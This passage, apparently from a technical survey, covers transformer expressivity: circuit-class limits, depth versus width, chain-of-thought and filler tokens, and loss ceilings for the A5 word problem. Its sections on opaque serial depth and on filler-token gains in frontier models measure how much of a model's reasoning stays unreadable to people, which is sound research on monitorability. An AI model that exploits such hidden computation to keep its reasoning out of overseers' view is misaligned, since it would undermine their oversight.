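A transformer can also overcome the limit by using more layers on longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed a transformer that repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies nine final layers. It recognises a given regular language at every length with one fixed set of weights, whereas Liu and colleagues' earlier tree needed different weights for each length. Looping can take a model beyond TC0 only if the number of repetitions grows with input length.

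If the weights may differ between layers and string lengths, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any regular language on strings of up to n symbols. A 32-layer transformer can therefore do this for strings of up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer one for strings of up to 262,144.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a similar result for graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path leads from one point to another. The network first marks all pairs of points joined by a path of at most one step. It then repeatedly marks each pair (i, j) for which some point k has a marked path from i and a marked path to j. Each repetition doubles the maximum path length covered, as in the lookup chains. For n points, this takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, or 32 layers for 128 points. It also needs n³ blank tokens, which is about two million for 128 points. The conjecture about rings that Sanford and colleagues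 used for lookup chains suggests that the depth can't grow much more slowly than log n.

Adding width to a transformer is a poor substitute for adding layers. Unless TC0 equals NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the A5 word problem at every input length only if its width grows faster than any power of that length.

Merrill and Sabharwal measured this trade-off by training transformers on 100 million A5 sequences of up to 1,024 elements. For each network, they recorded the last position n at which its accuracy was at least 95 per cent, and they kept the best run for each size. One series had between 6 and 24 layers at a width of 512. The other had six layers and widths w from 128 to 1,024. The fitted relations, with d for the number of layers, were

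d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

Doubling the solvable length thus takes about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven elements to that length. By the first formula, 6 layers can handle about 23 elements and 24 layers about 313. By the second, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to handle 313 elements. That figure is a huge extrapolation from four widths, but it shows how differently depth and width affect the solvable length.

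The theory predicted that the necessary depth would grow in proportion to log n, but it didn't predict the constants. At 64 elements, the construction uses 29 layers and the fit gives 13. A theorist could fit the constants on some depths and use them to predict the others, but the constants would then come from trained networks, not from the architecture.

These formulas may also explain the result for A4 × Z5. The constant-depth construction in the 2026 hierarchy uses eight layers for each modular counter, and this group decomposes into four such counters. The total of 32 layers is more than the tree needs for sequences of up to 64 elements. A network trained on short sequences may therefore do better with a tree, even though counting needs fewer layers for long ones.

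### What trained networks learn

Li, Guo and Andreas looked inside transformers to find out which method they use. They trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, with the correct state as the target at every position. Two kinds of experiment distinguish the methods:

- In probing, a simple classifier tries to read the current state from the vectors at a given layer. If the network worked through the sequence one element at a time, each layer would add one more solvable position. In a tree, each layer doubles the number.
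- In patching, the researchers change the first permutation and then restore the original vectors for the first t positions at one layer. If this brings back the original answer, the network was still using information from those positions. In a tree, information about the first permutation moves towards the end of the sequence in steps that double in length, so in later layers the researchers have to restore a much longer stretch.

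Neither kind of experiment found signs of step-by-step simulation. Some networks' behavior matched the tree algorithm. Others first computed whether the final permutation was even or odd, using attention heads that focused on the odd permutations in the sequence, and then used a tree to determine which permutation it was. Li and colleagues note that a network using one of these algorithms must show its patterns, but that showing them doesn't prove the network uses that algorithm.

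For five objects, the second method matches the structure of S5. A network can find a permutation's parity by counting, which leaves A5, for which no constant-depth method is known. But the networks also used a tree for three objects, even though counting could solve that whole task. So a task's circuit class doesn't determine which method training finds.

Which method a model learned depended on details of training. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each method. Pythia models tended to learn the plain tree if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the method based on evenness if they had not. In some cases, only the order of the training examples determined which method a model learned. Models that learned the plain tree generally did better on longer sequences, though both kinds failed abruptly not far beyond the training length.

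## Chain of thought as added serial computation

A transformer can also perform more sequential steps without extra layers by writing intermediate results and reading them back. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so a chain of T tokens takes T sequential passes. A 32-layer network that answers at once applies 32 layers in sequence, while the same network with a 1,000-token chain can apply about 32,000.

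In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that information can get from late layers back to early ones only through the written token. This route is narrow, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector that produced it may hold thousands of numbers.

### Parity with a running bit

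To compute parity with a chain, the model writes one token for each input bit: 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 if it is even. For the string 10110, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last token is the answer. Each new token depends on only two earlier ones, the previous chain token and the next input bit. The third token combines a previous token of 1 with an input bit of 1, which gives 0. A feedforward layer can store the four possible cases as a table.

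When a network writes out the running parity of a string, each step has a sensitivity of at most 2, however long the string is. This fits Hahn and Rofin's finding that the loss stayed flat around the solution for such a network.

The harder part of each step is finding the right input bit. To write the fifth running bit, the model has to attend to the fifth input bit, so it has to count its own tokens and match the count to a position. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solved this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. Attention computes averages, so a head can produce 1/5 more easily than 5. Layer normalisation can turn such fractions into a unit vector that depends only on the number v itself:

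φ(v) = (v, 1, −v, −1) / √(2v² + 2)

The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the numbers are equal and smaller otherwise. For 5 and 4, it is 0.9989. A head that puts all its weight on the highest score therefore finds the fifth bit.

The same construction simulates any finite automaton, using one token per input symbol and one more to accept or reject. For the five-card word problem, the model writes down the state after each shuffle, so each step is a lookup in a finite table. However, no constant-depth circuit family solves the whole problem unless TC0 equals NC1.

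### What a longer chain adds

Li and colleagues proved the AC0 bound for constant precision and, in the same paper, showed that a transformer with T chain tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. The chain lists each gate's value after the values of its inputs, so each pass only has to fetch earlier values and combine them. The construction uses constant precision, a fixed number of layers, and vectors whose size grows as log n.

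Together with the AC0 bound, this result shows that chain of thought adds computational power, without relying on any conjecture. A constant-precision transformer can't compute parity at every input length n if it answers immediately, but it can with a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with n. A chain of only about log n tokens isn't enough, because the model still can't compute anything outside AC0.

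The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, with position codes designed for the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal instead used log precision and one set of weights for all lengths. They proved that a transformer can simulate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with t(n) chain tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer with t(n) chain tokens in about n² + t(n)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, or with memory of about t(n) + log n.

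| Chain tokens for input length n | What the model can then solve | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| None | some problems in TC0 | logspace-uniform TC0 |
| About log n | no known problem that needs the chain | logarithmic memory |
| About n | every regular language, including the five-card problem | memory of about n, time of about n² |
| About n² | whether a directed path joins two points | memory of about n², time of about n⁴ |
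| Any fixed power of n | every problem in P | P |

The last row is an exact characterisation, since transformers with polynomially many tokens can solve all the problems solvable in polynomial time and no others. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their survey that transformers can simulate every Turing machine if the chain can be any length.

The upper limits hold for log-precision transformers in general. The constructions also assume saturated attention, a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and layer normalisation that can act on selected parts of a vector. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their constructions show what a transformer can express, and don't imply that training will find these solutions.

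### One step of a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step it reads the cell under the head, and a fixed table of rules gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. A transformer can't overwrite its earlier tokens the way the machine overwrites cells, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction each chain token records the new state, the symbol written and the move for one step. The model reconstructs the contents of a cell whenever it needs them.

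Suppose the tape was blank, the head started at cell 0, and the chain so far records five steps:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | right |
| 2 | 1 | b | right |
| 3 | 2 | c | left |
| 4 | 1 | d | left |
| 5 | 0 | e | right |

The chain doesn't record which cell each step used, so the model has to work this out from the moves. The sixth pass does the following:

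1. A head averages the moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1. The sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the machine is at cell 1. The layer-norm hash removes the denominator of the average.
2. A second head searches for earlier steps made at cell 1. Steps 2 and 4 match, and a small term in the score favours the more recent one. The cell therefore contains d.
3. The feedforward part takes the state from the last token and the symbol d, looks up the rule and outputs the next token.

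The input is on a separate read-only tape, and another attention head finds its current symbol in the same way. The number of layers needed for a step doesn't depend on how many steps came before it. Reconstructing the tape is a parallel search over the chain, which attention does well, and only applying the rules has to happen in sequence.

### Hierarchy, efficiency and precision

Some of the differences in the table above would be real only if unproved conjectures hold. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without any conjecture, that transformers can solve more problems with sufficiently longer chains. CoT(r) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with at most about r(n) chain tokens. For any reasonable r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, CoT(r) is strictly smaller than CoT(r^(1+ε)). For example, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01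 tokens but not with about n.

The proof starts from the classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Translating from transformers to Turing machines and back loses so much efficiency that the theorem alone shows only that n⁹ tokens can solve more problems than n. Le and colleagues padded the input to show that n² tokens can also solve more than n. Suppose they could not, and take a problem that can be solved with n³ tokens. If we pad its inputs with stars to length n^1.5, then n³ is the square of the new length, so by assumption n^1.5 tokens are enough. The model can write the stars itself with another n^1.5 tokens. The total is still less than n², so by assumption n tokens would also be enough for the original problem. Repeating the argument would make n tokens as good as any power of n, which contradicts the n⁹ result.

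The theorem doesn't provide an example of a natural problem that needs the longer chain. It also doesn't apply to chains shorter than the input, because padding works only when r(n) is at least n.

Turing machines are also a poor guide to how long a chain has to be. Their heads move one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can read any memory cell in one step, so simulating t steps of an ordinary program through a Turing machine can take about t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026) reduces this to about t log²(n + t), or t log(n + t) for programs without multiplication or division. Sorting n items takes about n log n program steps, so it needs only slightly more than n log n tokens, compared with roughly n² log n through a Turing machine. A chain that writes out every result needs at least log(n + t) tokens per step,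 because the results have that many bits and each token comes from a fixed alphabet.

These efficient simulations need slightly more than a standard transformer. One version uses hard attention and vectors whose size grows as log² n, another passes vectors instead of tokens from step to step, and a third adds a recurrent layer.

The layer-norm hash also needs high numerical precision to distinguish neighbouring positions. For positions v and v + 1, the inner product falls short of 1 by only about 1/(2v⁴). In 32-bit arithmetic, the scores of positions 64 and 65 both round to 1, so the head can't tell them apart. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid this by writing positions in binary, with one vector entry per bit. Their transformers use ordinary softmax attention and still need only a constant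 number of tokens per Turing-machine step, but the number of layers and the size of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the running time. Rounding to a common 16-bit format is then harmless for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

Brösamle and Eckstein also tested which theory better predicts the behaviour of trained models. They trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles, and the models began to fail once the chain exceeded a certain length. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had a negligible effect, though it should have helped if precision were the limiting resource, as the log-precision constructions suggest. Making the model larger clearly improved performance on long chains, as their own theorem suggests. They also let the model periodically replace its chain with a summary, so that the context has to hold only the memory the algorithm needs, however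 long it runs. With this change, small models reliably solved very hard puzzles.

This kind of test is useful for an optimality account because two theorems about the same architecture pointed to different resources, and the experiment showed which one mattered. However, the experiment covered only one task.

### How long a correct chain must be

The constructions show which chain lengths are sufficient, but an optimality explanation also needs lower bounds, which show which lengths are too short. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves such bounds for four tasks, assuming hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads.

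| Task | Minimum chain length, up to a constant factor | Best known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Path between two points, for E edges and V points | E log V | E log V |

The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing a small share of the input so that every vector in the network depends on at most c of the remaining bits. With H heads and L layers, fixing at most about cHL more bits then determines the first chain token. Repeating this for each later token determines a chain of length g by fixing about cHLg more bits. If g grows more slowly than the input length N, most of the input is still free when the whole chain and the answer are determined. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

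These bounds limit how short a correct chain can be. If a hard-attention model's chains for N-bit parity grow only as √N, the model must be wrong on some long inputs, whatever its weights. Hard-attention transformers can recognise a regular language without a chain if the language is in AC0. Otherwise, they need a chain whose length is proportional to that of the input.

The parity bound can't hold for all transformers with softmax attention, the kind real models use, because Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some model of attention allows chains that are both shorter than linear and learnable. Their experiments suggest that standard training doesn't find such chains. They trained ordinary transformers on parity for up to 500 bits, with chains that included only every k-th bit of the running parity. Training succeeded when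 k was at most about 3, so a 300-bit string needed about 100 tokens. The language models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least linearly with input length on parity and multiplication.

The bounds apply to the worst case, so a shorter chain may still produce the right answer on most inputs. They help explain why developers can shorten a model's reasoning only so far before it starts to make mistakes.

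### Learning to write the chain

Some theory also addresses whether training can find chain-of-thought solutions. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer softmax transformer without positional encodings, trained by gradient descent on worked examples of state tracking. They proved that it learns the task even for non-solvable groups such as S5. This was the first such guarantee for a problem outside TC0, assuming TC0 differs from NC1.

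The group's action determines how far the learned chain extends beyond the training length. In some tasks, exactly one change leads from any given state to any other, and the network generalises to much longer problems. In others, many changes have the same effect. For example, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards move the card in position 2 to position 4. In these tasks, attention spreads over irrelevant parts of the context, and the network generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length. Each round of training the network on its own longer chains can double this length.

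A long chain also gives errors more chances to occur. The expressivity theorems assume that every token is right. If each running bit for parity has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability of a right answer after 1,000 bits is (1 + 0.998^1000)/2, or about 57 per cent.

### Filler tokens add width

Chain tokens provide both more positions to compute at and more sequential steps. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, separate these two effects. Because we know their content in advance, the computer can process all of them together in one forward pass, and the longest path still goes through each layer only once. Repeating a block of layers does the reverse, adding depth without adding positions. For a network with L layers and an input of n tokens:

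| Addition | Longest path, in layers | Positions | Readable intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| T reasoning tokens | about TL | n + T | yes |
| T filler tokens | L | n + T | no |
| Running all layers r times | rL | n | no |

*Let's Think Dot by Dot (2024)* showed that this extra width can help, using a small Llama model trained on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A network with enough space can check all the triples at once. The advantage of filler tokens grew with the length of the list, and on some tasks they matched a real chain of thought. But since the number of layers stays the same, polynomially many filler tokens can't take the model beyond TC0.

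London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler tokens increase what a transformer can compute within these limits. With constant precision and vectors of logarithmic size, a transformer without filler tokens computes only part of AC0. Adding polynomially many lets it compute all of AC0, or all of TC0 if precision is logarithmic, in line with the exact results for padded transformers.

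The evidence on parity is mixed. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers learned parity with filler tokens but apparently not without them. Amiri and colleagues found that filler dots helped far less than running bits, even when there were many more dots than input bits. They also proved that the number of dots a hard-attention transformer needs to compute parity grows faster than any fixed power of N. That proof doesn't apply to softmax attention, because softmax attention can count with log precision. The two sets of experimental results may differ because the researchers trained the networks differently.

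### Filler tokens in frontier models

Large language models can benefit from filler tokens without special training, as Greenblatt showed with multi-hop questions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in code. The models had to answer immediately after a sequence of tokens that was the same for every question. Many improved, by up to 13 percentage points.

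The gains varied in ways that extra width alone doesn't explain. Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi and lists of animals. In Qwen3-235B, the kinds that helped most with multiplication when the prompt contained no examples hurt performance when it contained ten, and vice versa. In one experiment, the improvement remained even when the filler positions were prevented from attending to the question, so it can't have come from computation on the question at those positions. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention.

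*Reading Between the Dots (2026)* gives better evidence for real extra computation. On its tasks, filler tokens helped only when they came between the question and the answer, and not when they came before the question, as we would expect if the model uses these positions to work on a question it has already read. When the task was to recall two facts and add their values, accuracy rose from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent for DeepSeek V3 with 50 dots, and from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent for Kimi with 50 counting tokens. A model can recall two facts in parallel. When Kimi K2.5 wrote 25 counting tokens itself, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7 to 45.8 per cent.

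These results fit the theory but don't test its main prediction, that the advantage of reasoning tokens over filler should keep growing as a serial task gets longer.

### Loops add depth

A looped transformer can compute internally the steps that another model would write out as tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) makes this exchange precise for simulations of Turing machines. With L loops per token, the model performs L consecutive steps of an intermediate machine in a single pass and writes only the last state. This shortens both the chain and the context the model has to keep by a factor of L. For example, a chain of 10,000 tokens with one loop per token becomes 100 tokens with 100 loops each, and the amount of serial computation stays the same.

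The construction assumes that the input is already in the right places in the model's memory, and Zhou and Lu don't count the work of putting it there. They also conjecture that a model with many loops may be hard to train on text, because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on the steps between tokens. Their result shows that the number of written tokens measures serial computation only if we also know how much the model computes between them.

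### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure of this hidden part. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through its computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. To calculate it, we treat the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, mark the readable points, such as written tokens, and find the longest path between them. Adding T numbers takes log₂ T levels, because the circuit has to add them in pairs. (This is why the depth grows slightly with context length here, while threshold gates could do the addition in constant depth.)

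Such a calculation gives an upper bound, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound at full context length ranges from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the context adds only 20 to the largest model's bound.

Other architectures can have far greater depth. In a recurrent network, the longest hidden path grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model reasons by passing vectors instead of tokens from one step to the next, its depth is multiplied by the number of steps. If it can store unreadable notes and reuse them across conversations, its depth has no fixed limit.

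Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of size d and a context of S tokens:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. The same network with 1,000 steps of vector-based reasoning would have a depth of about 5.2 million. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's Astra is two or three times as deep as the company's earlier models, though they infer this from public statements.

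The calculated depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it up to 48 times, passing both tokens and vectors from each revision to the next. If the vectors are unreadable, the model's depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. Engels and colleagues reduced the vectors to a few likely tokens per position without loss of performance, which supports the lower figure.

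Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, a written token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text or other human-readable data, even if later training has made the chain hard to follow. Anyone who knows the design can therefore calculate the depth before training, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that people will understand the chain.

### A constraint set that depends on chain length

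With chain of thought, an optimality account no longer has a single constraint set. Let F_T be the set of functions from questions to answers that the architecture can compute with at most T chain tokens. A larger allowance includes every smaller one, so

F_0 ⊆ F_1 ⊆ F_2 ⊆ …

and the lowest achievable loss can only fall or stay the same as T increases. The loss now has to measure the final answer, because the model chooses the intermediate tokens itself and many different chains may lead to the same result.

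Chain of thought makes the account easier to test because an experimenter can set the number of reasoning tokens, T, without changing the architecture or the task, whereas changing the number of layers means building a new network. For parity, the theory predicts that the T needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the number of bits, at least for networks that behave like hard-attention ones. Filler tokens provide a control, because if T filler tokens help as much as T reasoning tokens, a lack of serial steps was not what limited the model.

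Researchers have to train a separate network for each token limit, as Amiri and colleagues did with their shortened parity chains. Cutting off a finished model's chain is not enough, because a model that has learned to write 1,000 tokens may use its first 50 to restate the question. Its accuracy when stopped there is a poor guide to the best function in F_50. Developers may also penalise tokens during training instead of setting a limit. The model then minimises its loss plus λT, where λ is the penalty per token, and may stop early even though a longer chain would have given a better answer.

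For looped models and models that reason in vectors, the constraint set depends on both T and how much serial computation the model can do between written tokens. For closed models, only the developer can calculate that amount.

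## Using a circuit class to define the best achievable predictor

Cognitive scientists used complexity classes to constrain explanations of the mind before anyone applied them to transformers. Besold and Robere (2013) describe the reason in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*. A theory of a cognitive capacity specifies a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the available data usually fit several mappings. Complexity theory can rule out some of them, because a brain with limited time and memory cannot compute every mapping.

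### The tractable cognition thesis

In 2008, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended the tractable cognition thesis. It accepts a theory of what the mind computes only if a system with limited resources could feasibly carry out the computation. Earlier researchers had taken "feasible" to mean solvable in polynomial time, a view called the P-Cognition thesis. This is too strict in one respect, because people often solve easy cases of problems that are hard in general. Van Rooij therefore proposed fixed-parameter tractability (FPT), which requires an algorithm that takes at most about

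f(κ) · n^c

steps. Here n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and κ is some other feature of the input that is small in practice. The function f may grow exponentially. If f(κ) = 2^κ and c = 1, an input with n = 1,000 and κ = 10 takes about a million steps, but one with κ = 100 is hopeless.

One objection is that membership in such a class excludes very little. People only deal with inputs of limited size, and a finite table could answer all of them, so every theory would pass. Besold and Robere reply that complexity theory describes how fast the required resources grow with input size. They read a hardness result as a limit, different for each problem, on the input size that a finite system can handle comfortably.

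With FPT, such a limit can yield a testable prediction. According to one theory of analogy, people match the objects in one situation to those in another. Van Rooij and others proved that this matching is tractable if the number of matched objects is small. *Why is a raven like a writing desk?*, a student thesis, derives the prediction that people should find good analogies quickly when there are few objects and do worse as the number grows. The evidence for such predictions is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails and the FPT version succeeds, but also one in social reasoning where the difficulty people experience doesn't follow the complexity of the task.

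The objection is still partly right. P contains problems that need n^100 steps, and several rival theories of the same capacity may all be feasible. We can use a complexity class to reject a theory, but not to choose among the theories that remain. An optimality explanation also has an objective, which we can use to make that choice.

Some theorists hope to avoid the constraint by saying that people only behave as if they were optimising. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examined five interpretations of "as if" and concluded that none of them solves the problem, so rational explanations must be tractable too. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that building resource limits into the optimum only moves the difficulty to evolution, which then has to find the best feasible program. For a neural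 network, training has to find that program, and the experiments on parity show that it can fail.

The idea that the mind is limited to tractable computations is a hypothesis, but theorists have proved that one forward pass of a transformer with logarithmic precision lies in TC0. So it may seem that we can define the constrained optimum as the best predictor in TC0.

### Why TC0 has no best predictor

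For some tasks, a circuit class contains no best predictor. Take the word problem of A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, and assume that TC0 differs from NC1. Every circuit family in TC0 then makes a mistake at some input length m. We can replace its circuit for that length with a table of the correct answers for all 60^m inputs. The new family still has constant depth and polynomial size, because we changed only one circuit. It does better at length m and just as well at every other length. So for every family in TC0, there is a better one in TC0.

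Looking at a single input length doesn't help either, because a full lookup table makes no mistakes at that length. TC0 allows this table, even though for sequences of ten elements of A5 it has about 6 × 10^17 rows, far more than any real network could store.

### The ceiling of a task

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, solve this problem by fixing the depth and the polynomial before looking for the best circuit. Let C_n(d, s) be the set of circuits for inputs of length n with depth at most d and at most n^s gates. The gates are those of TC0, and a circuit may also use a string r of random bits. If x is a random input and y(x) the right answer, the ceiling is the highest accuracy that any of these circuits can reach:

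shallow_n(d, s) = max { Pr[ C(x, r) = y(x) ] : C ∈ C_n(d, s) }

We then keep d and s fixed and let n grow. If s = 20, for example, a table for the A5 word problem fits at n = 12, where it has about 2 × 10^21 rows and the limit is 4 × 10^21 gates. At n = 13 the table exceeds the limit, and the excess grows with n.

A bound on the ceiling has to hold for every d and s once n passes some threshold, which may depend on d and s. Any particular transformer corresponds to circuits with some fixed d and s, so the bound applies to it from some length onwards, but the theory doesn't determine that length.

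He and colleagues also proved that the ceiling still applies if we run a transformer any constant number of times, even if it passes vectors instead of tokens between runs. The ceiling therefore applies to models that write a fixed-length chain of thought or revise a draft a fixed number of times. A model can exceed it only if the number of runs grows with the input.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

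If a problem lies outside TC0, every circuit family makes at least one mistake at infinitely many lengths. This is a statement about the worst case, while a network's training loss is an average over its data. One mistake among 60^n sequences would hardly affect the average. He and colleagues therefore distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit family gives the right answer on every input.
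- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by at least some fixed amount for all large n.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing. The remaining advantage must shrink faster than 1/n^k for every k.

The best accuracy a TC0 circuit can reach depends on the data as well as the function. Suppose that almost every sequence of A5 elements contains at most three non-identity elements. A TC0 circuit can number these by counting, pick out the first, second and third, and look up their product. This circuit is right on almost all the data, so the accuracy ceiling is close to 1, even though the word problem is as hard as before in the worst case. An optimality account would then predict a loss near zero.

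The table gives the ceilings for long inputs. The bounds for A5 and S5 (all 120 permutations) assume that TC0 differs from NC1.

| Task | Data | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding on a 60-position clock | any | 1/60 if uniform | 1 | not serial |
| A5 word problem | almost always at most three non-identity elements | depends on the data | approaches 1 | inherently serial |
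| S5 word problem | uniform | 1/120 | 1/60 | average-case serial |
| A5 word problem | uniform | 1/60 | 1/60 | maximally serial |
| Parity, with AC0 circuits | uniform | 1/2 | 1/2 | maximally serial |

The last row does not depend on a conjecture. The advantage of AC0 circuits over guessing on parity shrinks almost exponentially with n, so parity is as hard as possible, even on average, for constant-precision transformers covered by the AC0 bound. With log precision, parity is not a serial problem.

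### A source that ends with a product

To turn an expressivity limit into a prediction about a language model, we need a source of text and a loss. Suppose the source emits n random elements of A5, each with probability 1/60, followed by their product. Any predictor has an expected loss of at least log₂ 60 ≈ 5.91 bits on each of the first n tokens. Those tokens determine the last one, so the unconstrained optimal predictor has zero loss on it.

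A theorem from cryptography shows how much of this a TC0 predictor can achieve. *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014) hides bits in products of A5 elements to protect circuits against attackers who can see part of a computation. It compares random sequences of n elements with random sequences whose product is a given element α. If TC0 differs from NC1, then for every k there are infinitely many n at which TC0 circuits with at most n^k gates and k log n output bits can barely tell the two kinds of sequence apart: the probability that the output falls in any given set differs by at most n^(−k).

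The proof uses a way to scramble a sequence without changing its product. For random elements r₁, r₂ and so on, it replaces x₁, x₂, x₃, … by

x₁r₁, r₁⁻¹x₂r₂, r₂⁻¹x₃r₃, …

and leaves out the last random factor. When we multiply the new elements, each r cancels against its inverse. If a TC0 circuit had even a slight advantage at telling the two kinds of sequence apart, we could run it on many scrambled copies and use majority gates to count its votes. The result would be a reliable TC0 circuit for a problem that is as hard as any in NC1.

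A bound on cross-entropy follows in three steps, though neither Miles and Viola nor He and colleagues state one. Let q(α | x) be the probability the predictor assigns to α given the sequence x.

1. All 60 products are equally likely. The loss on the last token is therefore the average over α of the expected value of −log₂ q(α | x) among sequences whose product is α.
2. With log precision, q(α | x) has only O(log n) bits, so the theorem applies to it. Its distribution is nearly the same among sequences with product α as among all sequences. If no probability is below n^(−c), then −log₂ q(α | x) is at most c log₂ n, and averaging over all sequences instead changes the result by at most c log₂ n / n^k. (Raising smaller probabilities to this minimum costs almost nothing.)
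3. We can now average over α for each x separately. The average of −log₂ q(α | x) over the 60 elements is log₂ 60 plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution u and the prediction.

Together, these steps give

loss on the last token ≥ log₂ 60 + E[ KL( u ‖ q(· | x) ) ] − c log₂ n / n^k

The divergence is never negative, so at infinitely many lengths n, a TC0 predictor can improve on 5.91 bits only by an amount that vanishes as n grows. He and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that every TC0 family fails at all sufficiently large lengths, so their accuracy bound for A5 holds at all of those lengths.

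The formula also implies that a near-optimal predictor, with a loss close to 5.91 bits, must give nearly equal probability to all 60 elements, because the divergence must be small. A predictor that gives one element a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the others has a loss of about 6.78 bits, because that element is correct only about one time in 60. The account therefore predicts that the model will be uncertain rather than confidently wrong, which an experimenter can check from its output probabilities.

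The failure would be easy to miss in the average loss over all tokens. For n = 100, the unconstrained optimum averages 5.85 bits per token and the TC0 predictor averages 5.91.

#### Partial answers from counting

For S5, a TC0 circuit can determine whether the product is even or odd by counting the odd permutations in the sequence. This leaves 60 of the 120 possible products, so the best accuracy is 1/60 instead of 1/120. More generally, if a circuit can compute a feature of the answer that leaves at most m candidates, the best accuracy is at least 1/m. No such feature helps for A5, because A5 is a simple group, meaning that it has no smaller non-trivial quotient.

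Knowing whether the product is odd reduces the loss by one bit, from log₂ 120 ≈ 6.91 bits to 5.91. No TC0 predictor does noticeably better. To show this, we sample the predictor's answer from its own probabilities. Its accuracy then equals the average of q, the probability it gives to the right answer, and this average cannot exceed the ceiling of about 1/60. The average of −log₂ q is at least −log₂ of the average q, so the loss is at least about 5.91 bits. The predicted behaviour is now to rule out half of the permutations and treat the rest as equally likely.

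*Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026) gives a more general link between depth and loss. Suppose the context determines which tokens may come next, as in a programming language. Whenever a model gives the allowed tokens less than half the probability, its excess loss is at least one bit. A network with an expected excess loss of ε bits, for ε below 1, must therefore be deep enough to identify the allowed tokens with an error rate of at most ε. For the A5 source, this argument guarantees a loss of only about 0.98 bits, because it uses less information about the task than the direct argument.

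Kim also trained small transformers on text in which the value of an arithmetic formula determined the allowed tokens. The excess loss fell from 1.1 nats with two layers to 0.53 with eight (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When a separate program supplied the list of allowed tokens, the loss was close to zero at every depth, so the networks needed the extra layers to evaluate the formula.

#### Adding the running products

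Now suppose the source also outputs the running products before the final answer, as in a chain of thought. Each step is then a lookup in a table of 3,600 entries, and the loss on the final product returns to zero.

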